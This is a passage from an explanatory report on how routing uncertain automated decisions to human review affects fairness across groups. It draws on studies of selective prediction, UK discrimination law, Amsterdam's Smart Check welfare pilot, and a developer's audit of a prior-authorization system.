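|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 84% | 52% | 96% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 33% | 68% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 33% | 32% |

The threshold helps the first group most, so the gap between the first two grows from 24 to 27 percentage points. In the third group, confident mistakes outnumber confident right answers, so removing the uncertain cases lowers accuracy. Jones and colleagues proved that for any symmetric distribution that meets a condition on its shape, as the bell curve does, a stricter threshold always raises accuracy if the system starts out right at least half the time, and always lowers it otherwise.

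A system can be wrong about most of a group when it relies on a clue that is misleading for that group. For example, doctors often treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a model that reads X-rays may learn to look for tubes. It will then tend to miss patients who have fluid but no tube, and those patients may not have been diagnosed or treated yet.

Jones and colleagues tested five data sets that contain such clues. They grouped the examples in each set by correct answer and by whether the clue was present, then raised the confidence threshold.

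| Data set | What the model predicts | Misleading clue | Worst group's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Hair colour in photographs | Gender | Fell |
| Waterbirds | Whether a bird is a waterbird or a landbird | Water or land in the background | Mixed |
| CheXpert-device | Fluid around the lung | A support device, such as a tube | Mixed |
| CivilComments | Whether a comment is toxic | A mention of Christianity | Mixed |
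| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | Negation words | Rose slowly |

On MultiNLI, keeping only the most confident half of the answers raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst.

Jones and colleagues tested whether the classifiers performed unusually badly on the worst group. At each threshold, they compared the real classifier with a baseline that had the same numbers of right and wrong answers, picked at random without regard to group. The real classifiers did substantially worse on the worst group than the baseline did.

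Review can still help the worst group overall, despite these results. In the third row of the bell-curve table, the system is wrong on 60 of every 100 cases if nobody reviews any. With the threshold, 67 cases go to people, and 23 of the remaining 33 automated decisions are wrong. If the reviewers are good, the group ends up with far fewer errors, even though the remaining automated decisions are less accurate. Jones and colleagues also chose data sets already known to have misleading clues, and their groups depend on the right answer, so a result for men with one hair colour, for instance, is not a result for men in general.

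### What later studies found

Withholding uncertain predictions does not always widen gaps between groups. In *FairlyUncertain*, Rosenblatt and Witter (2024) tested this on five standard data sets, including credit and criminal-justice records. On census incomes, withholding about 17% of predictions with the best method reduced the error rate from 22% to 18%. The gap between groups in the share of favourable predictions barely changed, from 18 to 19 percentage points. Across the data sets, withholding uncertain predictions changed that gap about as unpredictably as withholding random ones. Withholding predictions may therefore leave an imbalance in outcomes unchanged, but whether it widens accuracy gaps is a separate question.

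The choice of confidence score can also affect how evenly review is spread across groups. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) tested three models that classify images by comparing them with written descriptions. They set thresholds so that each model would answer about 80% of cases, then compared the share answered overall with the share answered in the least-answered group. On the Waterbirds dataset, this gap was 13 to 22 points when confidence was the difference between the two highest scores. When confidence was the highest score alone, the gap was 4 to 6 points, but the overall error rate was 1.5 to 2.3 points higher.

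On a second data set, with 60 kinds of object in six settings, the same switch had little effect on one model's gap and reduced the others' by 2.6 and 4.3 points. It also raised the error rate in the worst setting by 5.4 to 6.6 points. Sahoo and colleagues point out that adding random noise to a confidence score also narrows the gap between groups, because it makes the selection more arbitrary. For one model on this data set, noise did at least as well as the switch on both the gap and the errors. An agency considering a "fairer" score should check whether adding random noise works as well.

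*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) notes that a model has fewer examples of small groups to learn from, so it is less confident about them and abstains more often. These groups can therefore get many reviews, which will show up in the review counts. A group can also get too few reviews because the system is confidently wrong about its members, and only a random sample of automated decisions can reveal this.

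An uneven selection may also affect the reviewers. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) found that standard methods of learning to defer can send people a disproportionate number of cases from rare categories. They then had 226 people classify sets of deferred cases that varied in imbalance, and found that imbalance can trigger human biases and worsen decisions. The categories were possible answers, not ethnic groups, but an investigator who sees mostly files from one group could plausibly develop a similar bias.

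### Two tracks of decision-making

In *Unequal Uncertainty* (2026), Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues ask whether a neutral uncertainty threshold can be unlawful in the UK. In their setting, a person makes every decision, usually after seeing the AI's prediction. With "selective abstention", the software withholds uncertain predictions, so some people get an AI-assisted decision and others an unaided one. With "selective friction", the decision-maker always sees the prediction, with a yellow flag if it is uncertain.

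Consider two loan applicants who are equally likely to repay. One belongs to a group with sparse credit records, so the model's prediction is uncertain and the software withholds it. That applicant waits longer, and the result depends more on which loan officer reads the file. Sargeant and colleagues think this is unlikely to be direct discrimination, because uncertainty depends on many things besides group membership. They consider indirect discrimination under section 19 of the Equality Act 2010 more plausible, and their argument has three steps:

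1. The threshold is a "provision, criterion or practice" that applies to everyone.
2. It puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage if the group's members more often end up in the slower and less consistent process.
3. The lender must then show that the threshold is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, such as preventing wrong refusals. That is hard if a less discriminatory alternative would work.

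The claim is stronger if the extra uncertainty comes from poor calibration for that group, since the lender could have corrected the calibration. Public bodies also have a duty to look for such problems. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held, without requiring proof of bias, that South Wales Police had breached this duty by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether its facial-recognition software was biased by race or sex.

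Sargeant and colleagues consider the warning legally preferable to abstention because it puts everyone through the same process and keeps a prediction that may still be useful. But they are uncertain whether the warning leads to better decisions. A loan officer may ignore the flag and accept a biased refusal. Worse, the model may recommend granting the loan, and the officer may treat the flag as a reason to refuse. In research they cite, most human overrides were no better than random or favoured groups that were already advantaged.

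Their analysis is a legal argument about hypothetical systems. Its preferred option, a warning on every uncertain claim, does not replace a routing rule, because it helps only if a person reads every claim and the agency has enough reviewers for only 500 of 10,000. The agency can still show those reviewers the system's proposal with a warning after they have recorded their own judgement.

The disadvantage in the second step also depends on the decision, because a person who takes over may delay a loan the system would have approved or may prevent a wrong refusal.

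### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's experience shows how hard it is to keep a rule even-handed. The city developed a model called Smart Check to choose which welfare applications to investigate. An investigator could ask for bank statements, summon applicants to city hall or visit their homes, and the investigation could delay payments. More than half of such investigations found nothing wrong, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a republished investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw.

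The model used 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, past benefits and number of recorded addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. It trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, whose labels partly reflected caseworkers' subjective judgement.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* compares the first version's results in several ways.

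| First version of Smart Check | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share the model wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Chance that a correct application was flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows show a heavier burden on non-Dutch applicants, while the last shows that a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. The city chose the second row as its fairness test because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that test, the burden on people with non-Western nationalities was also nearly twice that on people with Western ones.

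To correct this, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Where an investigation had been justified, it gave less weight to cases involving non-Western applicants and more to those involving Western applicants. It did the reverse where an investigation had not been justified. In tests on earlier applications, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. However, Lighthouse Reports found that the correction widened a gap the city had not examined, between full-time parents and people without children.

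The city then ran the model in a live pilot on nearly 1,600 new applications in 2023. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. The model also flagged more people than the city intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. A threshold set too low could explain the extra flags, but Lighthouse Reports found no simple explanation for the reversal. In a pilot of this size, chance may have played a part.

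The city stopped the pilot in November 2023, after spending roughly €500,000. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, said it would have been very difficult to justify continuing with a biased algorithm. In March 2022, the city's Participation Council, which includes benefit recipients, had called for the experiment to end, arguing that the model was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

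When Amsterdam stopped using the model, applications went back to caseworkers, who had also wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often, so the bias remained. The Pulitzer Center quotes Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, who was troubled that the city had in effect chosen a process with its own biases. Amsterdam knew about the caseworkers' bias because it had tested them by the same measure as the model. An agency that compares a new rule only with perfect equality can't tell whether the rule is fairer than its existing practice.

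### An audit by the system's developer

In the United States, health insurers often require approval before they will cover a treatment. Anterior sells a system that reads requests for this approval and either recommends granting it or escalates the case to a person. It never recommends a denial. In *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*, Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026), all of Anterior, compared the system's recommendations with nurses' decisions on 7,166 cases.

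| Groups compared | Error rates | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 5.8% and 6.3% | No meaningful difference |
| Ages 22–50 and 51 or over | 5.8% and 6.3% | No meaningful difference |
| Lower and higher socioeconomic status | 5.9% and 5.7% | No meaningful difference |
| Non-white and white patients | 6.7% and 7.3% | Inconclusive |

Selvaraj and colleagues compared error rates instead of approval rates because medical guidelines can legitimately lead to different approval rates by age or sex. They also accounted for which guideline applied to each case. The result for race is inconclusive because only 920 files recorded race. After adjustment, the true difference could have been about 5 points in either direction.

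The developer had an interest in a favourable result, and it made one easier to reach by treating differences of up to 5 percentage points as unimportant. With error rates near 6%, a group could have an error rate of 10%, about two-thirds higher, and still pass.

The error rate also combines wrong approvals with unnecessary escalations. If one group had 50 unnecessary escalations and 10 wrong approvals per 1,000 cases, and another had 10 and 50, both would have an error rate of 6%. But patients in the first group would face five times as many needless delays. An audit of a routing rule should therefore report the two kinds of error separately. It also needs something other than the nurses' decisions to compare against if the nurses might share the system's bias.

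### Choosing a remedy

The right comparison across groups depends on what review does to people. If reviewers check refusals to correct them, the agency should compare each group's missed errors and the accuracy of its automated decisions. If reviewers investigate claimants, the agency should also compare how often they investigate people whose claims were handled correctly. In the opening example, they investigate 10.3% of minority claimants whose claims were handled correctly, compared with 2.7% of other claimants whose claims were handled correctly.

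**Calibration within groups.** A good first step is to check whether the same stated chance of error corresponds to the same actual error rate in each group. If decisions on minority claims have a stated 5% chance of error but are wrong 9% of the time, they should get human review because 9% is above the 7% break-even point. The rule will leave them automated until the agency corrects the scores.

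A model's ratings can be almost equally well calibrated for two groups and still favor one of them. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) gave language models descriptions of emergency patients, then changed each patient's gender and first name. DeepSeek-V3.1, an older model, gave the female version the less urgent rating about twice as often as the male version, although its ratings were almost equally well calibrated against hospital admissions for women and men. Hiding name, age and gender removed the imbalance, but part of it returned when the model could see age.

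**Separate thresholds.** Another option is to set a different threshold for each group. *Classification with abstention but without disparities* (2021) offers a method that lets a designer choose each group's review rate and enforce a fairness constraint, but it leads to more abstentions. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) applies separate thresholds to models that return a list of possible answers. This made the worst-served group's lists contain the right answer more reliably than changes in training did. But in one test that group's average list grew from 1.08 to 1.28 answers, so the group would also get more reviews if every list with two answers went to a person.

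Sargeant and colleagues include separate thresholds for different groups among the less discriminatory alternatives, but in Great Britain, setting thresholds by race or sex could itself be direct discrimination.

Suppose the agency sets a minimum accuracy for each group, so that no more than 3% of automated decisions are wrong in either. For the minority, that would take about 680 more reviews a day if one in ten found an error, and people would then review 46% of minority claims. For checks on refusals, this target can protect minority claimants, and the extra reviews could be worth the money because a 10% chance of error is above the break-even point. For fraud investigations, the same target can be unjust, because it would put more than 600 additional minority claimants under suspicion every day without finding an error.

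Better training can avoid that choice. Jones and colleagues trained models to do well on their worst group instead of on average. Stricter thresholds then improved accuracy for every group, although small gaps remained on two data sets. This method needs group labels during training but not when the rule is in use.

The agency can also make reviews less burdensome for claimants. If it keeps paying them during an investigation and requests payroll records from employers itself, the 190 minority claimants it reviews needlessly each day lose much less, and reviewers can still find the 60 errors. This doesn't require data on ethnicity, but it doesn't help people whose errors the rule misses.

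In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, algorithmic fairness researcher Hilde Weerts objects to adding an optimization step afterwards instead of addressing the deeper causes of discrimination. One cause at the agency is its poor records on people with several employers. If better monthly data halved the system's error rate on minority claims to 4%, the error rate on the automated ones would fall from 5.7% to 2.9%, close to everyone else's 2.6%. This assumes the rule would still review 12.5% of minority claims and miss the same share of errors.
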